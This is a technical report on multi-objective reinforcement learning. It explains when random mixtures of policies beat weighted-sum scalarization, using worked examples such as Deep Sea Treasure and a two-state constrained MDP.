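# Mixing Policies or Mixing Objectives When Alignment Goals Trade Off

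## Policies, objectives and what it means to mix them

A system with several goals needs some way to trade them off when they conflict. A public transport network should keep journeys short and pollution low. A chatbot should help its users but refuse to help them hurt people. Designers have two standard options. They can mix the objectives by combining the goals into a single weighted score and searching for the behaviour that maximises it. Or they can mix the policies by keeping several behaviours, each good at something different, and choosing at random which one to run. The two methods sometimes reach the same outcomes, but in other cases one does better on every goal.

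The terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns from rewards. Its standard model, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, a probability for each next state given the current state and action, and a reward at every step. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state. When there are several goals, the reward at each step is a list of numbers, one per goal. A policy's score is also a list, made up of the expected total of each kind of reward, usually with a discount factor γ that shrinks later rewards. Each entry in the score is an *objective*.

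*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2014) sets out this framework and the most common way of simplifying it, *linear scalarization*. The designer gives the objectives fixed weights that add to 1 and ranks policies by the weighted sum of their scores. This is very convenient in practice because a weighted sum of rewards is itself an ordinary reward that adds up over time, so the standard algorithms for single-goal problems work on it unchanged.

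### Three policies and a coin

Roijers and colleagues describe a mining company that can send its equipment to one of three places. One has only the first mineral, another has only the second, and the third has both, but less in total. Suppose policy A scores (10, 0), policy B scores (0, 10), and the compromise policy C scores (4, 4).

If the first mineral has weight $w$ and the second has weight $1-w$, A is worth $10w$, B is worth $10(1-w)$, and C is worth 4 for any weights. At least one of A and B is always worth 5 or more, so C is never the best choice. An owner who wants balance will not get it by moving the weights toward fifty-fifty, because the best policy is all of A at $w = 0.51$ and all of B at $w = 0.49$.

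C is not obviously a bad policy, though. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* within a set if no other policy in the set scores higher on one objective without scoring lower on another. The *Pareto front* is the set of scores that Pareto-optimal policies achieve. A, B and C are all Pareto-optimal among the three, so C is on the front even though linear scalarization cannot find it.

If the owner tosses a fair coin at the start and follows A or B to the end, the expected score is (5, 5), which beats C on both minerals. Any chance of A between 40% and 60% also does. Once the owner allows lotteries, C is no longer on the front, and failing to find it no longer seems like much of a loss.

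If the compromise, C, scores (6, 6) instead, it beats the coin on both objectives, since the coin's expected score is still (5, 5). C is then the best policy for every weight between 0.4 and 0.6. The result depends on which side of the straight line from A to B the compromise falls. At exactly (5, 5), it ties with the coin. Lotteries are still useful when C is good, because an even chance of A or C has an expected score of (8, 3), a balance that none of the three policies offers alone.

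These scores are all expected values. A single toss never yields (5, 5); it gives the owner ten units of one mineral and none of the other. Someone who cares about whichever mineral they have less of in each run gets 0 from the coin and 4 from C, so they have good reason to prefer C. The geometry applies only to expected totals, so it does not refute that preference.

The gain from mixing does not always require randomness. In a problem that Roijers and colleagues adapt from a 1982 paper by White, three actions give rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step, the same shape as A, B and C. A deterministic policy that alternates between the two extreme actions beats the steady compromise on both objectives whenever γ exceeds 0.5. With γ at 0.9, alternating returns about (15.8, 14.2) and the compromise returns (10, 10), while an even lottery over the extremes has an expected return of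 (15, 15). Alternating gives nearly the same result as the lottery, provided that the process lasts long enough and later rewards still count.

### Why lotteries and weights lead to the same front

The expected score of a lottery is the average of its policies' scores, weighted by the probability of choosing each one. This holds for any policies because expectation is linear. With two policies, the expected scores of all possible lotteries form the straight segment between the two policies' scores. A set is *convex* if it contains the segment between any two of its points. With more than two policies, the expected scores fill the *convex hull* of the policies' scores, which is the smallest convex set that contains them.

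If the set of achievable scores is convex, every Pareto-optimal point in it maximizes some weighted sum of the objectives. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives the short standard proof, which is easy to picture with two objectives. The points that are better than a Pareto-optimal point P on both objectives form an open quadrant above P and to its right. No point in the set is better than P on both, so the quadrant and the set do not overlap. Both are convex, and any two convex sets that do not overlap can be separated by a straight line.

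That line must pass through P, because P is both in the set and at the corner of the quadrant. It cannot slope upward, or it would cut into the quadrant. So it slopes downward or, at the extremes, is horizontal or vertical, and all points on such a line have the same weighted sum for some pair of non-negative weights. The whole set lies on the lower side of the line, so P has the highest weighted sum in the set. The same argument works for more objectives, with a plane or hyperplane in place of the line. John Harsanyi's theorem about adding up different people's utilities uses closely related geometry.

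One of the weights may have to be zero. If the scores fill a round disc, the topmost point is Pareto-optimal, but it maximizes the weighted score only when the horizontal objective has zero weight. No weight has to be zero when the set is a polytope, a shape with finitely many corners and flat sides. To show this, Grand-Clément maximizes the total score while keeping every objective at or above its level at P. Because P is Pareto-optimal, the total cannot rise above its value there. The Lagrange multipliers $\lambda_i \ge 0$ on these minimum levels then give weights proportional to $1+\lambda_i$, all positive, for which P is a maximum.

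The other direction does not require convexity. Any policy that maximizes a weighted sum of the objectives with all weights positive is Pareto-optimal, since a policy that improved one objective without worsening any other would have a higher sum.

The supporting-line argument also implies a stronger result about compromises like the one at (4, 4). If no non-negative weights make a policy the best, then some lottery beats it on every objective at once, at least in expectation. This is because the policy's score cannot be on the upper-right edge of the convex hull. If it were, the supporting line through it would provide weights that make the policy the best.

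*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) shows that with K objectives, such a lottery needs at most K deterministic policies to reach any point on the Pareto front. For two objectives, a lottery between two policies is enough. The same bound holds for someone who ranks outcomes by a nonlinear function of the expected scores, as long as a higher score on any objective is always better.

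### Which sets of policies are convex

Whether designers need to add lotteries depends on which policies they allow. If the scores of those policies already form a convex set, a lottery adds no new scores.

The main case where this holds is the set of all stochastic policies of a finite Markov decision process, those that may choose their actions at random. The proof works by counting. For a given policy, let $\mu(s,a)$ be the expected number of times that it takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. The score on objective $i$ is then

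$$V_i = \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a)\, r_i(s,a),$$

a linear function of the table of counts. A table of non-negative numbers is possible exactly when the flow into each state balances the flow out of it. These are linear conditions, so the possible tables form a polytope, whose corners belong to deterministic policies. The set of scores is a linear image of that polytope, a kind of shadow, and hence is a polytope too. Dividing each count by the total for its state turns any table back into a policy:

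$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_b \mu(s,b)}.$$

The formula also applies to the averaged table that a lottery produces. Every lottery therefore has the same expected scores as some single policy that randomizes at each step and has no memory of the past.

Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, write that researchers had believed for more than a decade that the scores of such memoryless policies form irregular shapes, and that linear scalarization therefore misses parts of the front. They proved that the set of scores is convex, and point out that this follows from work on constrained decision processes going back to 1983. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, showed that the set is a convex polytope for processes of fixed length. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024), in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective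 MDPs?*, showed that policies at neighbouring corners almost always differ in the action taken in just one state. Their algorithm uses this to trace the front, solving one single-goal problem to reach it and then moving from corner to corner.

In this setting, every trade-off on the front maximizes some weighted sum. Finding a particular trade-off by choosing weights is harder, because all the policies along a flat side tie at one critical set of weights, and nearly every other weighting gives a corner. Weighted sums work better on curved fronts. *SURF* (2026) assumes a form of hidden strong convexity, roughly that the problem becomes strongly convex after a change of variables. Each weighting then has exactly one solution, which moves smoothly along the whole front as the weights vary.

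Deterministic policies are the clearest exception. If a policy must name one action in each state, a finite process has only finitely many memoryless policies, so their scores are isolated points. Qiu and colleagues show that no choice of weights can then select some Pareto-optimal points, as with C at (4, 4). Designers may have good reasons to accept this limitation. Roijers and colleagues note that choosing a patient's treatment by coin toss could be inappropriate, and Grand-Clément adds that randomizing leaves part of the decision to a random number generator, which is awkward to explain to practitioners.

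Even when there are gaps between points, weighting the objectives can still select each point if the upper-right edge bulges outward. For example, the scores (10, 0), (0, 10) and (6, 6) do not form a convex set, but each has the highest weighted sum for some choice of weights.

Limits on the form of a neural network can also push the edge inward. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (Hu, Xian and colleagues, 2023) studies a two-layer linear network that predicts several quantities from one shared hidden layer. If the layer has at least as many units as there are tasks, the network fits all of them as well as a linear predictor can, and no trade-off arises. In a narrower layer, the tasks share too few units, so fitting one better can mean fitting another worse. With a single hidden unit, the achievable scores lie on several curved surfaces, and a balanced Pareto-optimal point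 can sit in a valley where surfaces meet, where no choice of task weights reaches it.

Hu and colleagues tested this on three prediction tasks from a robot-arm dataset by training 100,000 such networks, weighting the tasks randomly each time. The results clustered near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, where networks do well on one or two tasks and poorly on the rest. Two specialized optimizers found balanced solutions in the middle. As a remedy, they propose drawing one of two trained networks at random and using its prediction. The expected loss on each task is then an average of the two networks' losses, so the set of scores becomes convex and the supporting-line argument applies again.

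It is unclear how far this carries over to large modern networks, because the proofs cover linear networks at two extreme widths, in supervised prediction rather than reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues also cite experiments on ordinary networks in which well-tuned weights matched or beat the specialized methods. The safe conclusion is that convexity for all stochastic policies does not guarantee convexity for the policies a particular network can represent.

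### Five things called mixing

Researchers use "mixing policies" for at least five different operations, and results about one often don't hold for another. Unless stated otherwise, this report uses the phrase to mean a *lottery at the start*, in which one policy is picked at random and then run to the end. Roijers and colleagues call this a mixture policy. Its expected score on each objective is always the average of the individual policies' expected scores, weighted by the probability of picking each policy.

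*Randomizing at every step* means drawing a policy afresh each time the system acts. Luo and Pappas use "mixing policy" in this sense. The expected scores need not equal the average of the policies' scores weighted by the same odds. Suppose A turns left at two junctions in a row, B turns right at both, and any other route scores zero on both objectives. A single fair coin toss at the start gives an expected score of (5, 5). A fresh toss at each junction produces a zero-scoring route half the time, so the expected score is only (2.5, 2.5), which is worse than the poor compromise C.

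The repair is to adjust the odds in each state. For two deterministic policies that differ in one state only, Luo and Pappas give the conversion for long-run average scores. To match a lottery that picks policy 1 with probability $b$, the system should follow policy 1 in that state with probability

$$\alpha = \frac{b\,\nu_1}{b\,\nu_1 + (1-b)\,\nu_2},$$

where $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are the shares of time that each policy spends there. If policy 1 spends 60% of its time in the state and policy 2 spends 20%, then matching an even lottery takes odds of 75 to 25. At the junctions, the general formula for $\pi(a \mid s)$ says to toss a coin at the first and then carry on in the same direction.

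Choosing actions at random at each step can also beat the lottery if the objectives have different transition probabilities. Grand-Clément gives an example with two possible worlds, where the objectives are the scores in each. One action earns a reward in the first world, the other earns a reward in the second, and the wrong action wastes a turn, with γ at 0.5. Always taking the first action scores (1, 0) and always taking the other scores (0, 4), so an even lottery between them has an expected score of (0.5, 2). A policy that takes the first action with probability one third at every turn scores (0.5, 3.2). It eventually tries the right action in either world, while each run of the lottery commits to one action.

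*Averaging network weights* makes a new network by combining the internal parameters, or weights, of two trained networks. (These are different from the weights on objectives.) The best-known version, the rewarded soup, trains one network per reward and then interpolates between them. The new network's scores need not lie between those of the original networks. Li and colleagues report that the method is provably optimal when each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters, a condition they call highly restrictive and inapplicable to decision processes in general.

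*Multiplying output probabilities* means taking the product of the probabilities that two policies give each action, then rescaling the results to add to 1. This operation is also used in tuning language models. Suppose one policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.70, 0.05 and 0.25, and another with 0.05, 0.70 and 0.25. An even lottery over the two policies leaves C at 25%. Multiplication raises it to about 47%, because C is the only option to which both policies give a substantial probability. Whether this helps again depends on how good the compromise is. If C scores (4, 4), the expected score on each goal is about 4.5 with multiplication and 4.75 with the lottery. If C scores (6, 6), the expected scores are about 5.5 and 5.25.

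*Routing by context* uses a deterministic rule to send some situations to one policy and the rest to another. It can do far better than a lottery because it can use each policy where that policy is strong. Suppose A earns its average of 10 by scoring 20 in one half of the cases and 0 in the other, and B does the same with the halves reversed. A router that can tell the halves apart has an expected score of (10, 10). A router that splits the cases evenly by a feature unrelated to where A and B score has an expected score of (5, 5), the same as the coin.

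## Deep Sea Treasure: a trade-off that weights cannot reach

Deep Sea Treasure is a small grid game that researchers use to test reinforcement learning with several goals. A submarine starts at the top left of a grid ten columns wide and eleven rows deep, and moves one square at a time. Each column holds one treasure on the sea floor, and the treasures get deeper and more valuable toward the right. The game ends when the submarine reaches a treasure. The two objectives are the treasure's value and the number of steps, which counts as a negative score.

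Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure Problem*, credit the design to Peter Vamplew and colleagues. They also prove that a dive that hits a wall or runs out of time is never Pareto-optimal, which leaves only the shortest route to each treasure as a candidate. With the original treasure values, all ten of these routes are Pareto-optimal among deterministic policies.

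| Treasure | Steps | Weighted score if a step costs 6.83 | Expected treasure from a lottery over the first and last rows, for the same expected steps |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | −5.8 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3 | −18.5 | 14.7 |
| 3 | 5 | −31.2 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 7 | −42.8 | 42.0 |
| 8 | 8 | −46.7 | 48.8 |
| 16 | 9 | −45.5 | 55.7 |
| 24 | 13 | −64.8 | 83.0 |
| 50 | 14 | −45.7 | 89.8 |
| 74 | 17 | −42.2 | 110.3 |
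| 124 | 19 | −5.8 | 124.0 |

### Why every weighted sum goes to an end

Only the ratio of the two weights matters, so it is simplest to say that each step costs $c$ units of treasure. A site worth $T$ at a distance of $n$ steps then scores $T - cn$. The nearest and farthest sites tie when

$$1 - c = 124 - 19c, \qquad c = \tfrac{123}{18} \approx 6.83.$$

At that penalty per step, the nearest and farthest sites both score −5.8, and the next best site scores −18.5. Lowering the penalty helps the farthest site most because it takes the most steps, while raising it hurts the nearest site least. So none of the eight sites in between wins at any penalty. With weights that add to 1, the switch happens at a treasure weight of about 0.128, so a designer who raises the weight from 0.12 to 0.13 sends the submarine to the farthest treasure instead of the nearest.

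Training gives the same result. *gTLO* (Dornheim, 2022) trained a neural network that takes a picture of the grid and a pair of weights as input, and tested it on 100 weightings. In all ten training runs, the network found both end sites and no others.

The result depends on the treasure values, and other versions of the game use values that make the front bulge outward. Dornheim notes that earlier evaluations of linear methods on image versions of the game used such variants, so the methods' success there does not carry over to the original.

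### What the lottery gains

An even lottery between the nearest and farthest sites yields an expected treasure of 62.5 in an expected 10 steps. Deterministic policies of similar length yield far less, with 16 units in 9 steps and 24 in 13. If the submarine heads for the farthest site with probability $(n-1)/18$ and for the nearest otherwise, the expected length is $n$ steps. At 9 expected steps, the lottery yields on average more than three times as much treasure as the site that is 9 steps away.

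This requires only one random choice. The nearest treasure lies directly below the start, so the submarine can go down or right at random on its first move and then follow a fixed route.

Researchers often grade a set of policies by its *hypervolume*, which for two objectives is the area of the region of scores that the set matches or beats, measured from a fixed bad reference point. With a reference of no treasure and 25 steps, all ten sites together cover 1,155 and the two ends cover 762, the same figures Dornheim reports. Linear scalarization therefore loses a third of the front's hypervolume, but only if the designer insists on a deterministic policy. With lotteries over the two ends allowed, the expected scores cover 1,869, about 60% more than all ten deterministic policies.

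Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues argued in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts* (2008) that scalarization has fundamental limits as a way to find Pareto-optimal policies. In 2009, members of the same group proposed a remedy that still starts with scalarization. They used weighted-sum learning to find deterministic base policies, then gave two methods for combining these into a mixture policy for episodic tasks such as a dive. The mixtures matched a user's preferences better than methods restricted to deterministic policies did, and the group found them efficient to construct.

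### Average returns and actual returns

The main objection to the lottery, as with the mining company's coin, is that no single run is balanced. Half the dives bring back 1 unit after one step, and the other half bring back 124 units after nineteen steps.

Whether this matters depends on what the owner's preferences apply to. Let $u$ be a utility function that turns a list of scores into a single number, and let $R$ be the list of total rewards from one run. The literature on multi-objective learning distinguishes two criteria:

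$$\text{SER} = u\big(\mathbb{E}[R]\big), \qquad \text{ESR} = \mathbb{E}\big[u(R)\big].$$

The *scalarized expected return* (SER) applies the utility function $u$ to the average return across runs, while the *expected scalarized return* (ESR) applies $u$ to each run's return and then averages the results. The two are equal if $u$ is a weighted sum, but otherwise they can differ greatly.

Suppose the submarine has air for 20 steps, the owner values each unused step at 5 units of treasure, and what counts is whichever is smaller, the treasure or the value of the unused air:

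$$u(T, n) = \min\big(T,\; 5(20 - n)\big).$$

The best of the ten sites is worth 50, takes 14 steps to reach, and has a utility of 30. The even lottery between the nearest and farthest sites has an expected result of 62.5 units in 10 steps, so its SER is the smaller of 62.5 and 50, which is 50, well above the best site's 30. But a dive to the nearest site has a utility of 1, and a dive to the farthest has a utility of 5 because it leaves only one step of air. The lottery's ESR is therefore 3, a tenth of the best site's utility.

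The ESR result does not depend on this function. The ESR of a lottery is the average of its policies' ESRs, so it cannot exceed the best of them. Someone who judges each run separately and can already use the best policy in the lottery never gains by randomizing at the start.

Cassimon and colleagues suggest choosing between SER and ESR by asking how often the policy will run. SER fits a traffic-light controller, because it runs repeatedly and should be judged by how well it moves traffic overall. A search for a good neural network design runs once and the user keeps what that run finds, so ESR fits. They consider nearly all the standard benchmarks, including the original Deep Sea Treasure, closer to the single-run case.

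Repetition helps the lottery if the results add up before anyone judges them. Over 100 dives with a fair coin, the average treasure per dive is typically within about 6 units of 62.5, and the average length within about one step of 10. The owner of a fleet can skip the coin and alternate dives between the two ends, which gives averages of exactly 62.5 and 10. In *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning*, Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues (2017) developed two algorithms that learn policies of this general kind, whose behaviour changes over time, and found substantial improvements over fixed deterministic policies. Repetition helps less if each run affects a different person, because fair odds may not make up for an unequal result.

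SER also has the practical drawback that, in a random environment, the right action can depend on what happens in situations that did not occur. Suppose a current carries half of all dives straight onto a treasure worth 100, while the others can stop with nothing or spend 15 more steps to fetch 60. An owner who wants an expected treasure of at least 50 in as few steps as possible should have the unlucky dives stop, because the lucky ones already bring the average up to 50. A learning rule that compares only an unlucky dive's own prospects, 0 or 60, would send the submarine on.

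*A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley, 2020) constructs an example in which random transitions keep methods that learn action values from finding the policy with the highest SER. *An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments* (Ding, Vamplew and colleagues, 2025) studies the same limitation experimentally.

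### Finding one balanced policy

An owner who judges each dive separately needs a single policy from the middle of the table. The owner can find one with a nonlinear rule, but not by weighting the objectives.

One common rule is *Chebyshev scalarization*. It starts from an ideal point $z$ made up of the best achievable value of each objective, here 124 units of treasure and 1 step. It then picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from the ideal is smallest:

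$$\min_\pi \; \max_i \; w_i\,(z_i - V_i^\pi).$$

Suppose the designer divides each shortfall by the objective's range, 123 for treasure and 18 for steps. The site worth 50 is then the best choice because its larger shortfall is the smallest of any site's. It falls short by 74/123 on treasure and 13/18 on steps, so its larger shortfall is 0.72, compared with 0.81 for the site worth 24, 0.89 for the site worth 74, and 1 for each of the two ends.

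Other weights select the other middle sites. If the designer sets each weight to 1 divided by a chosen site's shortfall on that objective, both of the site's weighted shortfalls equal 1. Every other site on the front is worse on one objective, so it has a weighted shortfall above 1 and is not selected. This holds for any shape of front.

The standard algorithms are poorly suited to learning a policy with such a rule. They work out the value of a route from the values of its parts, which requires the score of the whole to be the sum of the scores of the parts. But the largest shortfall of a route is not the sum of the largest shortfalls of its parts. Dornheim cites an earlier result in which Q-learning, a basic algorithm of this kind, reached a hypervolume of about 938 with the Chebyshev rule, compared with 762 from weights and 1,155 for the full front.

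Thresholds do better here. The designer asks for at least a certain amount of treasure in as few steps as possible. A threshold of 20, or any other between 16 and 24, selects the site worth 24. In *thresholded lexicographic ordering*, the algorithm counts treasure only up to the threshold, so all actions expected to reach it tie, and the algorithm picks the fastest. Dornheim trained one network to handle a range of thresholds. The network reached an average hypervolume of 1,154.6 and found all ten sites in every run, except for two sites that it missed in one of the ten runs.

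The method applies only to tasks of limited length in which the thresholded reward arrives entirely at the end. Deep Sea Treasure meets that condition, as does a simulated metal press that Dornheim used as a second test. The press forms a flat blank into a cup, and the learner sets the holding force five times during the process. The goals are to make the wall even and use little material. Weighted sums found solutions only near the two ends of the front, while thresholds found solutions across the whole range. Choosing at random between the two ends would not help a buyer who inspects each cup, because no single cup would balance the two goals.

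*Divide and Conquer* (Röpke, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general procedure, Iterated Pareto Referent Optimisation (IPRO), which turns the search for the front into a series of constrained single-goal problems. A solver receives a minimum score for each objective and either returns a policy that beats all the minimums or reports that none exists. Each answer rules out part of the search space. If the solver finds a policy, worse policies can be ignored, and no policy can beat it on every objective. If the solver finds none, no policy beats all those minimums.

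In Deep Sea Treasure, the two ends of the trade-off are easy to find by maximizing each objective alone. The procedure could then search for more than 1 unit of treasure in fewer than 19 steps. Suppose the solver returns the site worth 50 at 14 steps. Any remaining sites must be less valuable and quicker to reach, or more valuable and slower. A search for more than 50 units in fewer than 19 steps finds the site worth 74. A search for more than 74 units in fewer than 19 steps finds nothing, which completes that part of the search.

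At every stage, the unexplored regions put an upper limit on how far any missing policy can be from those already found. Röpke and colleagues prove that the procedure reaches any chosen tolerance in a finite number of rounds. With two objectives, it needs at most $k_1 + k_2 - 1$ rounds, where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are the objectives' ranges divided by the tolerance and rounded up. For ranges of 123 and 18 and a tolerance of 1, the maximum is 140 rounds. This maximum grows exponentially with the number of objectives. The proof assumes a solver that gives correct answers, which neural networks do not always do, so the procedure backtracks when a later result contradicts an earlier one. In their experiments, it matched or outperformed methods that need extra assumptions about the front or the environment.

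### A nonlinear rule can choose the lottery

A nonlinear rule will often pick a lottery if it is applied to expected scores and the designer allows lotteries. In the Chebyshev example, the best single site was the middle one, with a largest shortfall of 0.72. An even lottery over the two end sites falls short of the ideal by half the range on each objective, so its largest shortfall is 0.5, and the rule ranks the lottery above the middle site.

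Luo and Pappas prove that K objectives require at most K deterministic policies, which explains why such lotteries stay simple. If the rule always prefers a higher score on any objective when the others stay the same, its best choice must lie on the Pareto front, just as with positive weights. The front is part of the boundary of a polytope in K dimensions, so each of its flat faces has at most K − 1 dimensions. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point on a face with $d$ dimensions is a weighted average of at most $d + 1$ of its corners. The corners belong to deterministic policies, so a mixture of at most K such policies is enough.

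Luo and Pappas prove this for long-run average costs in finite processes, but the argument about faces and corners applies to any polytope of expected scores, including the one for Deep Sea Treasure. The relevant edge there has only two corners, the nearest and farthest sites, so the nonlinear rule only sets the probability of choosing each.

The plain Chebyshev rule does not quite meet the theorem's condition. It depends only on the largest shortfall, so improving another objective may leave the score unchanged. Adding a small weighted sum of the objectives fixes this, and Röpke and colleagues use such an *augmented* version. The theorem also does not support lotteries for someone who judges each run separately. A single policy is enough for them, although its best actions may depend on how much reward it has already collected.

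### Nonlinear rules in training

Larger learning systems often use *proximal policy optimization* (PPO). It estimates each action's *advantage*, meaning how much better the action turned out than the policy's average in that state, and raises or lowers the action's probability accordingly. PPO keeps updates small by clipping the learning signal. Once an action's probability has moved more than a set fraction from its old value, typically 20%, the clipped signal gives no incentive to move it further in that direction.

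Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tried four ways of adding a nonlinear rule to PPO, and none worked reliably:

- **A smooth maximum.** This replaced the weighted sum of the objectives' learning signals with a function that concentrates on one of them. At strong settings training became unstable, and at weak settings the function was close to an ordinary weighted sum.
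- **A pull toward known good policies.** This added a bonus for the distance between the current policy's expected return and that of a better one. But the bonus was the same for every action in a given state, so it carried no information about which action to take.
- **Nash bargaining weights.** These gave each objective a weight inversely proportional to its margin over a worst-case value. When the margin was small, a slight error in estimating it produced a large swing in the weights.
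- **A switch between rules.** This used a nonlinear rule only where clipping was inactive. The learning signal then jumped whenever an objective crossed the boundary.

They attribute the problem to PPO's clipping band, which suits a signal proportional to the advantage. A nonlinear rule stretches the signal in some places and shrinks it in others, so the band is too loose in some directions and too tight in others.

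This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin because Ambadkar and colleagues give no measurements for the four variants. They also describe the smooth maximum as favouring whichever objective is doing worst, but PPO maximizes these learning signals, and the formula as written gives the most weight to the largest weighted signal. The smooth maximum's failure is therefore weak evidence about rules that do protect the worst-off objective.

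Their main result, about weighted sums, makes missing compromises harder to diagnose. Suppose an action has an advantage of +1 on one goal and −0.9 on another, with weights of 0.5 each, so the weighted advantage is +0.05. If the action's probability has already risen past PPO's clipping band, PPO clips this positive signal to zero. If PPO instead clips each goal's signal separately before applying the weights, the negative signal remains and pushes the probability back down.

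This change alone raised the hypervolume from about 150,000 to 376,000 on a simulated humanoid robot that trades speed against energy. With the usual order, the learned front collapsed to a single point. A learned front can therefore have gaps because of the training method, even when suitable weights exist. In Deep Sea Treasure, the gap comes from the shape of the front itself, and Ambadkar and colleagues acknowledge that their method would find only the two ends because it is still linear.

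*GraphAllocBench* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results for nonlinear rules. Jiang and colleagues trained PPO with a smoothed Chebyshev rule on simulated city-planning problems. Of the four methods compared, it was the most robust on the hardest problems with sparse rewards and non-convex fronts, although another method achieved the highest hypervolume on most problems. A likely reason for the difference is that Jiang and colleagues applied the nonlinear rule to the reward and left PPO's calculations unchanged, while Ambadkar and colleagues changed the advantages or the learning signals built from them.

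The smoothed rule still had trouble when a front was both non-convex and broken into separate pieces. In one problem, an objective gave no reward until the city had produced more than five units of a good. The trained policy often stopped before reaching that threshold, so it used up resources for no reward. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (Shah and Jeewa, 2025) likewise found, in a comparison on discrete-action tasks, that scalarization functions often approximate the Pareto front poorly.

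## A two-state problem whose best policy must randomize

Designers often state a trade-off as a limit. The submarine's owner, for example, might ask for as much treasure as possible in an average of ten steps, rather than weighing treasure against time. A *constrained Markov decision process* has one reward to maximize and one or more others whose expected totals must stay above or below set limits. Even a very small problem of this kind can have a best policy that chooses between actions at random.

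Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives a two-state example. A system starts in either a left state or a right state. On the right it can only stay, which earns +1 on both of two rewards. On the left it can stay, which earns 0 on both, or move right, which earns +1 on the first and −1 on the second. The rewards conflict only on this move. The aim is to maximize the expected first reward while keeping the expected second reward at zero or above. For simplicity, the discount factor γ is 0, so only the first step counts.

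Let $b$ be the chance of starting on the left, and $p$ the probability that the policy stays there. The two expected scores are

$$V_0 = b(1-p) + (1-b) = 1 - bp,$$
$$V_1 = -b(1-p) + (1-b) = 1 - 2b + bp.$$

Staying more often lowers $V_0$ and raises $V_1$ by the same amount, so the best policy stays just often enough to bring $V_1$ up to zero. If $b$ is at least one half, that means

$$p^* = \frac{2b-1}{b}.$$

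With $b = 3/4$, the best policy stays with probability 2/3 and has a value of 0.5. The only two deterministic policies are always moving and always staying. Always moving has a value of 1, but its $V_1$ of −0.5 violates the limit. Always staying meets the limit with 0.25 to spare, but its value is only 0.25.

| Chance of starting on the left | Best probability of staying | Value of the best policy | Value of the best deterministic policy within the limit |
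|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The coin exactly doubles the value whenever $b$ is strictly between 0.5 and 1. When $b$ is just above 0.5, requiring a deterministic policy lowers the achievable value by about half a unit. This loss is nearly the whole gap between the best and worst policies, since always staying has the lowest value.

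Moving is sometimes allowed because the limit applies to an average. The quarter of runs that start on the right produce a surplus of 0.25 on the second reward. Each move from the left lowers that reward by one unit, so the surplus offsets moves in a quarter of all runs, or a third of those that start on the left.

This also makes the best policy depend on where runs tend to start. In an ordinary Markov decision process, some deterministic policy is optimal for every starting distribution. Here the best action probabilities in the left state change with $b$. The limit permits only staying if the system is certain to start on the left, and the choice never arises if it is certain to start on the right. Always staying is therefore optimal for either known start, but it earns half of what is possible when the start is uncertain.

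### A price at which every policy ties

Designers usually handle a limit by adding it to the objective. They multiply the second reward by a weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier, and maximize $V_0 + \lambda V_1$. This is linear scalarization again.

On the left, staying is then worth 0 and moving is worth $1 - \lambda$. At any price below 1, the best policy always moves and breaks the limit. At any price above 1, it always stays and wastes half the available value. At a price of exactly 1, the priced score is

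$$V_0 + V_1 = (1 - bp) + (1 - 2b + bp) = 2 - 2b,$$

which does not depend on $p$. With $b = 3/4$, every policy scores 0.5, including the one that always breaks the limit.

So λ = 1 is the correct multiplier, and it gives the correct value. For any λ ≥ 0, the maximum of the score plus $\lambda V_1$ is at least as high as the best value within the limit, because adding a non-negative multiple of $V_1$ never lowers the score of a policy within the limit. The lowest of these upper bounds is 0.5, at λ = 1, and the best policy achieves it, but the multiplier doesn't identify which policy that is.

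Szepesvári calls it the scalarization fallacy to believe that solving the weighted problem also solves the constrained one. Once the penalty weight is fixed, the weighted problem has a single reward, so some deterministic policy is optimal for it. If every solution of the weighted problem also solved the constrained one, a deterministic policy would always be good enough, and the two-state example shows that it isn't. The best constrained policy is among the solutions of the weighted problem, but when it has to randomize, it ties with infinitely many others.

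Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. In equilibrium, both players choose each move with probability one third. If Bob plays this way, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does, even if she always plays rock. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win. He can exploit any strategy of hers except the uniform one.

In the constrained problem, Alice chooses the policy to maximize $V_0 + \lambda V_1$, and Bob chooses $\lambda \ge 0$ to minimize it. If Alice always moves, $V_1$ is negative, so Bob can make the total as low as he likes by raising $\lambda$. If she always stays, $V_1$ is positive, so he sets $\lambda$ to zero and she gets 0.25. If she stays two thirds of the time, $V_1$ is zero and she gets 0.5 whatever $\lambda$ is, which is the most she can guarantee.

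The same thing happens in larger problems. *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026) studies a scheduler that decides which of two sensors should report on three changing sources. The scheduler may transmit in at most half of the time slots on average. As the penalty for each transmission rises, the best deterministic schedule for each penalty transmits less often, but the frequency falls in steps and jumps from above 0.5 to below it. The best schedule within the limit therefore has to randomize.

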